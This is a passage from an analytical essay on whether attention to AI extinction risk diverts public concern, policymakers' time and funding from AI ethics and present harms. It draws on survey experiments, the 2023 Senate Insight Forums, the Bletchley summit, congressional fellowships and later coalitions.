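The researchers took real headlines and the text that introduced each story, and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of *The New York Times* so that the style would be the same for every group. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated statements about what AI might do.

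In February the researchers asked 3,000 Americans how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, each kind of outcome. They came to think that this "capability" question mixed up how probable a harm was with how bad it would be, so in May they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons how likely each outcome was within ten years and, in a separate question, how significant its impact would be. In June they asked 4,800 other Americans all three questions.

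The table gives the change in ratings among people who read the catastrophe headlines. The adjusted p-value accounts for the number of comparisons in the study, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant.

| Rating | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
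| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The catastrophe headlines raised fears of catastrophe, as expected. Six of the seven estimates of their effect on concern about present harms are also above zero, though only the February estimate is significant. If anything, the pattern resembles affect generalisation more than distraction.

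The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which only just misses significance. People who had read about extinction thought that present harms would matter less if they happened, and this is the one result that supports the critics of 2023. Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question in June with a larger sample and found a small rise. The p-value they report implies that the June result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one in May. Half of the people in the May sample were British and nobody in the June sample was, so the headlines may have had an effect in Britain but not in America. Chance is the simpler explanation, given how many comparisons they made.

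In June, participants in every group also rated present harms above catastrophe on capability and likelihood, and rated the two about equal on impact. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of" alertness to present ones. People on the safety side have welcomed the study. The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, for instance, quotes its abstract.

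The study gives a good answer to one version of the distraction claim, that frightened people stop caring about ordinary harms. It cannot settle another version, that catastrophe stories displace other news, because the control group read nothing and the catastrophe headlines therefore replaced no other stories. A newspaper may run an article about extinction instead of one about a faulty welfare algorithm, and ethics then loses the concern that the second article would have raised. Estimating that loss would require comparing the group that read about catastrophe with the group that read about present harms, and then finding out how often one kind of story replaces the other, which a survey experiment cannot measure.

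The experiments also tested only brief exposure. Five headlines take a minute or two to read, and participants gave their ratings in the same sitting. By February 2024 they had lived through a year of news about AI and extinction, so the control group had been exposed to it too. If that coverage had already changed how people think about bias, the experiments would miss the change because it would be present in every group. Ratings are also a weak test of priorities, for the same reason as in climate surveys. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the risks and to sign a petition for responsible AI development, which is closer to making a choice, but they based their conclusion on the ratings.

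A factor analysis, which identifies answers that tend to go together, put ratings of catastrophe and ratings of present harms in separate groups. People seem to hold different attitudes to these two kinds of danger, and concern about one can rise with or without concern about the other.

Public concern is also only indirectly linked to the resources that the critics said they were losing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI systems as human, takes the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but leaves open what they imply for funding, expertise, regulators' attention and institutions' agendas. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can obscure documented harms, which could happen even if the public worried about those harms as much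 as ever.

### Searches and followers in 2023

People's behaviour is better evidence of attention than their survey answers. In late 2023 a writer who works in AI governance, and who places himself nearer to the safety camp, looked at Google searches since January 2022 for 14 subjects. These included several ethics advocates, the organisations they work with, and topics such as algorithmic bias and copyright. Searches for the advocates and organisations mostly stayed level or rose after the wave of news about AI extinction risk in spring 2023.

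That comparison can't separate the effect of extinction news from the effect of the AI boom, so he also built a causal model. The model assumes that general interest in AI drives interest in both extinction and each ethics subject, and that interest in extinction may also affect interest in the ethics subject. If nothing else drives both extinction interest and ethics interest, the relationship that remains after adjusting for general interest is the effect of extinction interest. He measured effects in standard deviations. An effect of 0.3 would move a subject from a typical week to one busier than about 62% of weeks.

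| Search subject | Estimated effect of interest in extinction | Change after spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender, co-author of *Stochastic Parrots* | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| "AI ethics" | −0.1 | +1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | +1.3 |

Every subject in this table except algorithmic bias has an estimate that is statistically distinguishable from zero. None of the nine subjects outside the table does, so the evidence consists of two gains, two losses and ten results that can't be distinguished from no change. The copyright result is weak evidence, as he acknowledged, because most searches for the word have nothing to do with AI. His write-up gives less attention to the small loss for "AI ethics", which is closer to what the critics feared.

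The last column shows that interest in a subject can grow even while another subject draws attention away from it. Searches for "AI ethics" and copyright rose more than almost anything else in the data, although, according to the model, interest in extinction kept both from rising further.

The author called his model inaccurate and his evidence weak, because other influences surely affect both kinds of search. The timing alone makes those influences hard to separate. The Swiss researchers had ten months of climate news from before the pandemic to base a prediction on, but only eight days passed between the release of GPT-4 and the letter calling for a pause. The diagram also allows influence in only one direction. The *Stochastic Parrots* team's reply to the letter may have led some of their own readers to look up extinction, and the model would count those searches as interest in extinction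 helping the team.

He also checked Twitter follower counts and found that ethics advocates gained followers at least as fast during and after the wave of news as before it. Whittaker, Bender and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who writes the sceptical newsletter AI Snake Oil, each had a sudden jump in followers around that time or soon after.

These gains went to people known for challenging claims about AI, which suggests that the spillover came from the dispute itself. Reporters covering the pause letter needed someone to disagree with it, and Reuters devoted a story to researchers who did, including Mitchell. But readers who followed Bender for her view of the letter did not necessarily go on to read about algorithmic bias, for which the estimated effect is smaller and may be zero.

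### Extinction as a campaign message

Both models assume that talk of extinction moves the public strongly enough to draw many people away from present harms or bring many new people to AI. Campaigners' tests have given this assumption little support. *From catastrophic to concrete* (2025), by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, the Seismic Foundation and the agency Blue State, reports a test of messages on 1,063 respondents in which extinction was the weakest theme. It argues that campaigns centred on extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation, and that concern about AI rises when people hear about nearer harms such as losing a job.

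It offers psychological reasons. People avoid thinking about their own deaths and underestimate anything that grows exponentially, as the abilities of AI systems may. Listeners recognise nothing from their own lives in a story about the end of humanity, but they might in one about a call centre closing.

The result counts against Richards and colleagues' belief that extinction is so terrible that it distorts judgment, at least among the general public. It also limits the other side's argument, because if most people are unmoved by the prospect of extinction, it will lead few of them to AI ethics. On this evidence, extinction talk probably has little effect in either direction on public concern about present harms, as Hoes and Gilardi's ratings also suggest.

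Campaigners may change their message in response. A safety organisation that takes the advice will talk about jobs, and its advertising will raise concern about a subject that most people consider part of AI ethics. Such a campaign would appear as a gain for ethics in a count of news stories by topic, even though safety donors had paid for it and the policy it promoted might be a limit on training large models.

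Survey respondents are also the wrong people to ask about some of the critics' complaints. Haven was addressing senators, and Buolamwini was worried about legislative attention. A minister who spends an hour discussing extinction with Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the technology, may react quite differently from someone who reads one sentence about it in an online survey.

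## Policymakers' time

A committee can hear only one set of witnesses at a time. Hearing days, staff hours, summit sessions and space in a bill are all close to fixed within a year, so the fixed-pool model should fit policymakers' time better than any other resource. It is also easier to count hearing slots than to measure worry. Haven's and Buolamwini's 2023 complaints were about policymakers' time.

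### Why leaders take issues in turn

*The Politics of Attention* (2005), by the political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner, starts from the fact that a government, like a person, can think hard about only a few things at once. Governments get around this limit by delegating to committees and agencies, which work in parallel, each on its own subject. Most issues stay with them for years. Presidents, party leaders and the full chamber take issues more or less in turn. They tend to notice problems late and respond all at once, so policy stays the same for long periods and then changes suddenly.

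Congressional hearings on biased hiring software and engineered pathogens need not compete, because different committees can hold them on the same day. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) describes a week in September 2023 when one Senate panel discussed AI legislation, another transparency and a third the government's own purchases of AI. For top policymakers, an hour spent on extinction does take an hour from something else, but that is more likely to be a war or the budget than algorithmic bias, which has seldom reached them. The two AI causes compete directly only where somebody has set aside a limited number of slots for AI.

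Capacity can grow over a longer period. In *The Politics of Information* (2015), Baumgartner and Jones describe how Congress added subcommittees, staff and hearings in the 1960s and 1970s, took up many more subjects as a result, and later let much of that capacity shrink. In 1995 it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, whose specialists had advised members on new technologies. A government that takes AI seriously can rebuild such expertise or found new institutes, but that takes years, and the founders of an institute decide what it will work on.

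### The UK summit of November 2023

The British government limited its summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 to about 100 participants. The first day had four roundtables on risk. According to the UK government programme, one was on misuse, including biological and cyber attacks, one on unpredictable leaps in capability and one on loss of human control. Catastrophic risk therefore had three of the four roundtables, while bias shared the fourth with election disruption, crime, online safety and global inequality.

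The organisers gave their reason before the summit, in an introduction to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023). They thought misinformation, bias and mass automation were "best addressed by the existing international processes" and by each country domestically, though they wrote that they did not mean to "minimise" these issues. They listed work at the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7, along with Britain's own white paper on AI regulation, and wanted the summit to complement these efforts without repeating them.

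That is a reasonable division of labour for some harms. A pathogen released in one country threatens all the others, while discrimination in hiring falls mostly under national law. The division is less convincing for misinformation, which crosses borders easily. The forums where governments discuss these subjects also differ in their access to senior politicians. The prime minister spent the second day of the summit with a small group of governments, companies and experts, while an OECD working group rarely gets an audience like that.

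Whether ethics lost anything depends on what those ministers would otherwise have done. They are very unlikely to have flown to England for a summit on biased algorithms. More likely there would have been no summit, in which case bias gained part of a roundtable it would not have had. The government also held workshops beforehand with bodies such as the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute, and its summary of that engagement describes discussion of AI's "broadest possible impacts". On this view, the summit added two days to the time governments spent on AI. Someone who takes the summit as given and asks how its hosts filled it will see a small fixed pool of time, split three to one.

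### Nine forums in the US Senate

The American counterpart that autumn had a very different balance. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary committee hearings could not keep up with AI, so he and fellow senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young invited outsiders to nine closed meetings, the AI Insight Forums. The dates and numbers below come from Miller's tracker.

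| Date in 2023 | Subject | Guests | Among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Opening forum | 22 | Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Deborah Raji |
| 24 October | Innovation | 21 | Investor Marc Andreessen; Max Tegmark, Future of Life Institute; Derrick Johnson, NAACP |
| 1 November | Workforce | 15 | Economist Daron Acemoglu; officials of five unions |
| 1 November | High-impact uses | 16 | Margaret Mitchell; Arvind Narayanan; Hoan Ton-That, Clearview AI |
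| 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 | Damon Hewitt, Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law |
| 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 | Mutale Nkonde, AI for the People; Mark Surman, Mozilla |
| 29 November | Transparency and copyright | 19 | Computer scientist Cynthia Rudin; Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, actors' union |
| 6 December | Risk, alignment and doomsday scenarios | 17 | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Janet Haven, Andrew Ng |
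| 6 December | National security | 21 | Eric Schmidt; Alex Karp, Palantir; Patrick Toomey, American Civil Liberties Union |

The guests add up to 165, the total Fortune (2023) reported. The four hosts, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, list 31 people for the first forum, probably because they include colleagues who came with the main guests. For example, the list includes both Mark Zuckerberg and Nick Clegg from Meta.

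Five of the nine forums, from workforce to copyright, dealt mainly with present harms, and they had 84 of the 165 seats. Catastrophic risk had one forum and 17 seats. If the hosts had given it a second forum and kept the total at nine by taking time evenly from the other eight, present harms would have lost five eighths of a forum. That fraction is the diversion rate in the formal model, and it is high because AI was the only subject in the pool. But nine was not a firm limit. Schumer had announced ten subjects in June, and the hosts later combined copyright and transparency into one forum and held two forums on each of three days.

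Seats at forums on present harms did not always go to people worried about those harms. Of the first 108 guests, 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities. At the forum on high-impact uses, several people told Miller that Ton-That, whose company sells facial recognition to the police, got a notable amount of speaking time. Representatives of financial firms talked mostly about the benefits of AI in banking. Dominique Harrison, who works on racial equity, wanted to answer them but ran out of time. Sixteen guests shared two hours, which would have been seven and a half minutes each even if no senator had spoken. Harrison and Mitchell lost time to companies, and that could have happened without anyone from AI safety in the room.

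Ethics advocates also took part in the doomsday forum. Schumer opened it by asking each guest for the probability that advanced AI would end in disaster. The discussion then turned to whether that was the right disaster to worry about, and Okezue Bell, who runs the technology group Fidutam, described discrimination and disinformation as harms that could "snowball" into larger ones. Haven, who had warned the Senate in writing about distraction, also attended. Russell complained that the hosts had invited people with a financial interest in saying there was no extreme risk, and that few guests had talked about how to prevent one. With only two hours for seventeen people, both sides had reason to want more time.

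Attendance by senators fell much faster than the number of slots. More than 65 of the 100 senators came to the first forum. Apart from the hosts, eleven came to at least part of the forums on elections and privacy, five to the national security forum and two to the doomsday forum. A hearing may get a slot on a crowded calendar without getting much attention from the people who vote. By that measure, extinction risk got little attention in the Senate in December 2023, half a year after the signatories had called it a global priority.

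### Both agendas in one order

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that covered both agendas. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and it told agencies to act on discrimination, privacy, fraud and harm to workers. Safety and security had one of its eight main policy sections, and workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy had one each.

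Combining subjects like this eases the limit on policymakers' time because the president makes one decision for all eight, and departments can then do the work in parallel. A housing department official who writes guidance on tenant-screening software would not otherwise be testing models for help with bioweapons. Buolamwini, who warned that same month about the flow of legislative attention, called the order comprehensive. Some ethics critics criticized it, but mostly because they thought it would be hard to enforce or gave too little attention to training data.

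It is unusually easy to combine the two agendas in an executive order. A bill has to pass through committees with separate jurisdictions, and each added subject can bring new opponents as well as new supporters. The departments also had to compete for a small number of staff who understood AI. A president can also revoke an order. Donald Trump revoked this one on his first day back in office in January 2025, which ended its provisions for both agendas at once.

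### A remit that leaves out bias

The UK announced a permanent AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit. The two-day event increased the capacity for policy work, because the institute would have its own staff, who could work on AI all year. But a new institute does not help every cause whose advocates want its time.

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, set out a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and stated that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change".

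Both statements can be true if bias had been a small part of the work. The chair, Ian Hogarth, said that the focus had been on security from the start. News coverage made the shift sound larger. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that the institute would "no longer" focus on bias, which implies that it had done so before. The official announcement did not use that phrase. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies the effects of AI and data on society, was among those who objected. If Hogarth was right, ethics work lost few staff hours that February, but it also lost its claim to a share of the hours the institute might add as it grew.

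This kind of exclusion is worse for a cause than a small share, because a cause with no share gains nothing even when the pool grows. The institute could double its staff without assigning anyone to work on discrimination. Its officials could still help indirectly, for example by developing model tests that bias researchers can use.

When the government renamed the institute, it divided harms by whether they threaten security, which put some present harms on each side of the line. The change was therefore not a victory for extinction over ethics. The institute gained a new team, run jointly with the Home Office, to work on crimes that include child sexual abuse imagery, which is a present harm. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name reflected risks with "security implications". A written statement to Parliament, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025),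 still listed danger from "the models themselves", so loss of control remained included. Kyle announced the change at a security conference and said it would help economic growth. Those priorities explain the exclusion of bias at least as well as any fear of extinction does.

### Fellows in congressional offices

Members of Congress have limited time, but charities can pay for more staff to help them. Under a 1970 law, non-profits may pay the salaries of fellows who work in Congress or federal agencies. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, the large safety funder now called Coefficient Giving, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised Politico's finding that Senators Heinrich, Rounds and Young each had a fellow working on AI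 or a related subject. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had helped draw up plans to license AI and whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that the network would turn Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrain technology companies now.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains and places such fellows. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied a few weeks later in *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2023). Open Philanthropy had incubated the programme and given almost $3 million for its 2022 class, but he described the relationship as hands-off. He said that Horizon took no policy positions and refused money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes, and that fellows and their host offices decided what to work on, such as auditing AI tools for equity. He agreed that government should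 have this expertise permanently and in-house.

His reply deals with instructions, but a funder can influence an office without giving any. Most Horizon fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology. An office that receives a free expert on engineered pathogens will probably hear more about them, even if the expert never gives an opinion on policy. Hosts can choose only from the fellows available, and in 2023 safety donors were paying for a large part of that pool.

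The Insight Forums allow a rough check on the fellows' effect. Three of the four hosts had one of these fellows, yet they gave catastrophic risk one of the nine forums. Lazzaro mentions no fellow in Schumer's office, and Schumer himself had put doomsday scenarios on the list in June. This is only weak evidence against the idea that fellows took over the agenda, because nobody knows what the schedule would have looked like without them, and much of their influence would show up in letters and draft bills rather than in the schedule.

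A later Washington Examiner article, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Two of the fellows Horizon profiled had worked on export controls on advanced chips, which many effective altruists and many national security hawks support. Jim Banks, a Republican senator who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American buyers priority for such chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had played a part. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight called the arrangement a conflict of interest. A person close to Horizon said that the fellows' views varied widely and that some were sceptical of effective altruism.

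The fellows do add staff hours. A charity-funded staff member does not displace someone working on bias, so the pie expands at this level. Competition begins when several advisers want the same half-hour with the senator. In Jones and Baumgartner's terms, philanthropy can enlarge the part of government that works in parallel but not the part that handles issues one at a time. More staff for one cause can therefore mean less of the senator's time for the other.

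Ethics funders could use the same law. Horizon paid most fellows a base salary of $105,000 a year, so the $1.33 million that Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League in 2023 would have covered the base salaries of about four fellows for three years. Both sides spend little compared with the companies. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, almost six times the $11.8 million that Good Ventures gave Horizon in 2023.

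### Bills and hearings since the forums

Members of Congress can introduce as many bills as they like, so a count of bills is a better measure of their interest than of how they spend scarce time. Between June and November 2023 they introduced bipartisan bills on liability for AI content, privacy, workers' rights, labelling, election interference, deepfakes and transparency, all concerned with present harms. The attention to extinction that spring had not stopped them from writing bills about other things. A bill next needs a committee's time, which is harder to get. After the forum on elections, Amy Klobuchar said that her bill to ban deceptive AI in election advertising, which already had Republican co-sponsors, needed more of them before a committee would take it up. When the last forum ended, Rounds handed the whole subject back to the committees.

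The plan the hosts published in May 2024 gives a sense of who gained from this activity. Its first and longest chapter, on innovation, fills more than four of the roughly sixteen pages of recommendations, while the chapter on workers takes less than two. The four senators had spent an autumn hearing about present and future dangers, but their largest request, in the innovation chapter, was for at least $32 billion a year for AI outside defence. Much of that would pay for research and computing, and a little for testing models.

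Laws passed in 2025 show that a legislature can deal with several AI harms in one year. In May President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. In September California's legislature passed bills on catastrophic risk from the largest models, on companion chatbots (with protections for children), and on employers' use of software to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the first two and vetoed the third. The legislature had already passed the third bill, so it did not fail for lack of legislators' time.

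Three bills in one state are too few to establish a trend, and they don't settle the question for 2026. A count of hearings by subject would be better evidence, but the standard count is badly suited to the question. The database that Baumgartner and Jones began assigns each congressional hearing since the 1940s one subject from a fixed list, and AI is not among the main subjects. A hearing on biased hiring software may go under civil rights or labour, and one on AI-designed pathogens under health or defence. A researcher would have to pick out the AI hearings by hand and code each for the harms discussed. If the totals for child safety, jobs and catastrophic risk all rose, that would show that AI was taking time from other business, but not whether any one of the three would have had more hearings without the others.

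## How one side's gains or losses spread to the other

AI safety and AI ethics can help or hurt each other even when no money or time moves between them, because they have some laws and opponents in common and many outsiders barely tell them apart. Budgets and hearing schedules miss these effects, since they show only what the two causes might take from each other.

### Radicals and moderates in one movement

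A movement's radicals can harm its moderates if the public blames the whole movement for what the radicals do. They can also help if donors and officials start to see the moderates as the reasonable alternative. The sociologist Herbert Haines called both outcomes *radical flank effects* in a 1984 article on the funding of the American civil rights movement. His later book, *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*, argues that the growth of Black radicalism helped the mainstream organisations.

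Haines's main evidence is the money that seven organisations received from outsiders, such as churches, unions, foundations, companies and the government, between 1952 and 1970. He ranked the organisations from moderate to radical, with the National Urban League at the moderate end and the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC) at the radical end. Morgan (1990) summarises his findings in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*. The moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957, and the movement's total rose sharply in the 1960s. After 1965 the income of SNCC and CORE generally fell. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped to increase the moderates' income.

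On this account, total funding grew but the radicals' funding fell. If AI safety is the radical flank, alarm about extinction would bring money to AI ethics and might eventually reduce AI safety's own funding, the opposite of what critics feared in 2023.

The data are poor, with estimates and gaps making up 46% of the income figures. Haines also had no income series for the Black Muslims or the Black Panthers, although he credits their growing appeal with making the moderates more acceptable. Sympathy for the movement grew as Americans watched television footage of police attacking marchers, and this could have raised the moderates' income without any help from radicals.

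Experiments avoid that problem. In 2022 the social scientists Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two on the animal rights and climate movements, with about 2,800 participants. People supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, such as destroying property. The moderate group looked less radical by comparison, and people identified with it more. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect.

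Given that last result, any flank effect in AI was probably weak, because the people who warned of extinction in 2023 made a radical forecast but used ordinary methods, writing letters and testifying to senators.

It is also unclear which community is the radical flank. Someone who finds extinction far-fetched will see the Algorithmic Justice League's demand for tests of facial recognition as moderate. A technology executive may see the safety researchers he employs as moderates and Gebru's institute, DAIR, which challenges the power of companies like his, as radical. Pause AI, a protest group that wants to halt development of the most powerful systems, may be the radical flank for both communities.

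Donors must also see the two groups as working for the same cause. A donor who disliked SNCC could give to the Urban League and still support civil rights, but someone who fears that humans will lose control of AI does not reduce that risk by paying for an audit of hiring software. Different donors have supported the two AI causes for most of their history, which suggests that few saw them as substitutes.

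Officials may respond more readily to moderate demands when other groups make more radical ones. Haines points out that Congress answered the racial crisis of the 1960s with laws on school integration and voting that the older civil rights organisations had long demanded. A government under pressure to pause AI might likewise pass a milder law on testing or transparency, which people in AI ethics also want.

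### A small field and a crowded one

Publicity for one cause can also make a whole kind of organisation familiar. Organisational ecology, a branch of sociology, studies how populations of organisations grow and decline. In *Dynamics of Organizational Populations* (1992), Michael Hannan and Glenn Carroll use it to explain the history of labour unions, newspapers, breweries and banks. The two forces in their theory both depend on density, the number of organisations of the same kind.

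The first is legitimation, the extent to which people take a kind of organisation for granted. The founder of the first AI policy institute had to explain to donors and recruits what such a thing was for. The tenth founder had an easier time, and the five-hundredth would gain almost nothing from the 499 before her. The second force, competition, grows slowly at first and then faster and faster, because each new organisation is a possible rival to all the existing ones. If N is the number of organisations, the rate at which new ones appear is proportional to

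N^α × e^(−γN²)

where α, between 0 and 1, is the strength of legitimation and γ is the strength of competition. The rate peaks when N equals √(α/2γ). With invented values of 0.5 for α and 0.0001 for γ, that is 50 organisations. At 10 organisations the founding rate is 57% of its peak, at 100 it is 67%, and at 150 it is down to 23%. The death rate follows the opposite curve, falling at first and then rising.

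If safety and ethics groups form one population, each new safety institute makes an ethics institute easier to start until the total reaches 50, and harder after that. But they may be only partly one population. In a 1994 study of Toronto day-care centres, Joel Baum and Jitendra Singh found that existing centres discouraged new ones that would take children of the same ages and encouraged those that would take other ages. Safety and ethics groups with separate donors would be like centres for different ages, and the more donors they share, the sooner they start to compete.

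The new fortunes from AI companies strengthen competition by creating shared funders, but they also let the field support more organisations. If the second effect halved γ in the example, the peak would move from 50 organisations to about 71.

At the turning point, small groups would begin to close while the total was still rising, foundations would reject proposals they thought were good, and new institutes would hire their directors from existing ones. Some ethics groups may already have reached this point. Humanity AI's open call can pay for between 10 and 133 projects, depending on their size, and the number of good proposals it rejects will help show how crowded the field is. Technical AI safety groups seem further from the turning point, since their largest funder was still making record grants in 2026.

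Hannan and Carroll fitted their curves to industries with a century or more of data. The AI field is too young for that. The AI boom has also been increasing the number of both safety and ethics groups, which would look like legitimation even if neither kind had helped the other.

### Rules that serve both causes

An institution that serves both causes weakens competition between them even when the budget is fixed. Suppose an office that collects reports of AI incidents costs $5 million a year to run, plus $1 million for each kind of harm it covers. Separate offices for safety and ethics would cost $12 million a year, and a joint office would cost $7 million. A government with $12 million could open the joint office and have $5 million left for other work on either cause.

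Whether both causes gain from an incident-reporting law depends on how it defines an incident. California's 2025 law on the largest models requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which it defines in terms of catastrophe, loss of control and stolen or altered models. It counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The law would not require anyone to report software that wrongly stopped benefits for 10,000 families. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 counts breaches of the rules that protect fundamental rights as serious incidents, so a discriminatory hiring system could qualify.

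Outside audits raise the same problem of scope. The White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement with six American companies, provides for independent assessments of their safety practices. In the Center for AI Safety newsletter's summary, none of the accord's four commitments mentions discrimination. An auditor with access to a company's models could test them for bias as well as dangerous abilities, but only if someone requested and paid for the extra work.

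Published information is easier to share. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House in September 2026 to release its voluntary AI security framework. A civil rights lawyer and a researcher on bioweapons can read the same document for different purposes without leaving less information for each other.

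Liability can spread from one kind of harm to another through precedent. If a court ruled that a chatbot's maker owed teenage users a duty of care, people harmed by an AI-driven cyberattack could cite the ruling, and this would not take up legislative time with another bill.

### The moratorium on state AI laws

The strongest example of the two causes acting together is the campaign against a federal ban on enforcing state AI laws. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. The ban would have covered Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination as well as any state law on catastrophic risk. More than 140 organisations, including civil rights and labour groups, signed a letter against it. On the safety side, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed it in *The New York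 Times*, and Encode, the youth group that had joined the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, lobbied against it.

On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The time safety lobbyists spent opposing it also helped AI ethics, because the moratorium threatened both fields.

The two communities achieved less than the vote suggests. State attorneys general and Republican governors also opposed the moratorium, mostly to defend their states' powers. A compromise had collapsed the night before, and senators who had favoured a moratorium voted with the majority once they had clearly lost. Fortune (2025) attributes the defeat to bipartisan opposition in general.

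The defeat also brought in money on both sides. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, emerged as backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry. Public First Action, the pro-safeguards group that Anthropic supports, had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Its organisers credited a backlash against the industry's spending. Anthropic had given $20 million of that, so about $60 million came from other donors. If the organisers are right, the industry's spending increased the total money available for AI safeguards. But most of the new money went to election campaigns, and it will help AI ethics only if the candidates it supports also vote for rules on bias or surveillance.

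A threat to both sides can also be narrowed so that it falls mainly on one. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A coalition of civil rights organisations objected that the order would undermine states' ability to protect residents from AI harms (Lawyers' Committee, 2025). The order specifically criticised Colorado's discrimination law, but its proposal for a national law overriding state AI laws exempted child-safety laws. Federal negotiators could go further and offer national safety rules in return for an end to state rules on bias. Safety groups would then have to choose between winning those rules and protecting their allies, a choice they did not face with the all-or-nothing moratorium of 2025.

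### The Pro-Human AI Coalition

Cooperation went beyond defence in 2026. In March the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, coordinated *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* reports that the declaration has 34 principles, including a ban on legal personhood for AI, labels on AI-generated content and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. The signatories included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon. Meredith Whittaker, who had dismissed extinction risk as a ghost story in 2023, also signed, as did Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists to warn of it.

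Whittaker's signature shows that someone can reject the safety side's forecast and still want many of the same laws. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* displays the logos of 42 organisations, including Pause AI, ControlAI, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and the consumer group Public Citizen. Data & Society, DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League are not among them. Data & Society and DAIR did sign a joint statement with the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, and with Ekō and the Economic Security Project, which both appear on the declaration. The two networks therefore overlap, but the groups that led the criticism in 2023 have mostly stayed within their own.

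The Pro-Human AI Coalition followed on 15 September, according to Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026). Its founders include Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Frank McCourt, the businessman behind Project Liberty, which works to give people control of their online data. Omidyar Network, which has long funded AI ethics, sits on the steering committee with Aguirre's institute and Mila, an AI research centre in Montreal. The coalition lists AI Safety Asia, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, the Atlantic Council and a group that studies AI's psychological effects among its members. A few weeks later it had more than 60 members, according to *Frank McCourt élargit son combat aux géants de l’IA*, an article on the fan site Football Club de Marseille, which covers McCourt because he owns the city's football club.

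The large sums associated with the coalition are not its budget. McCourt has committed $500 million to Project Liberty (2024), which had its own programme long before the coalition existed. Humanity AI's $500 million comes from ten foundations, only one of which is Omidyar. The Future of Life Institute spent $8 million on advertisements in five states under the slogan "Protect What's Human" in early 2026, before the coalition began.

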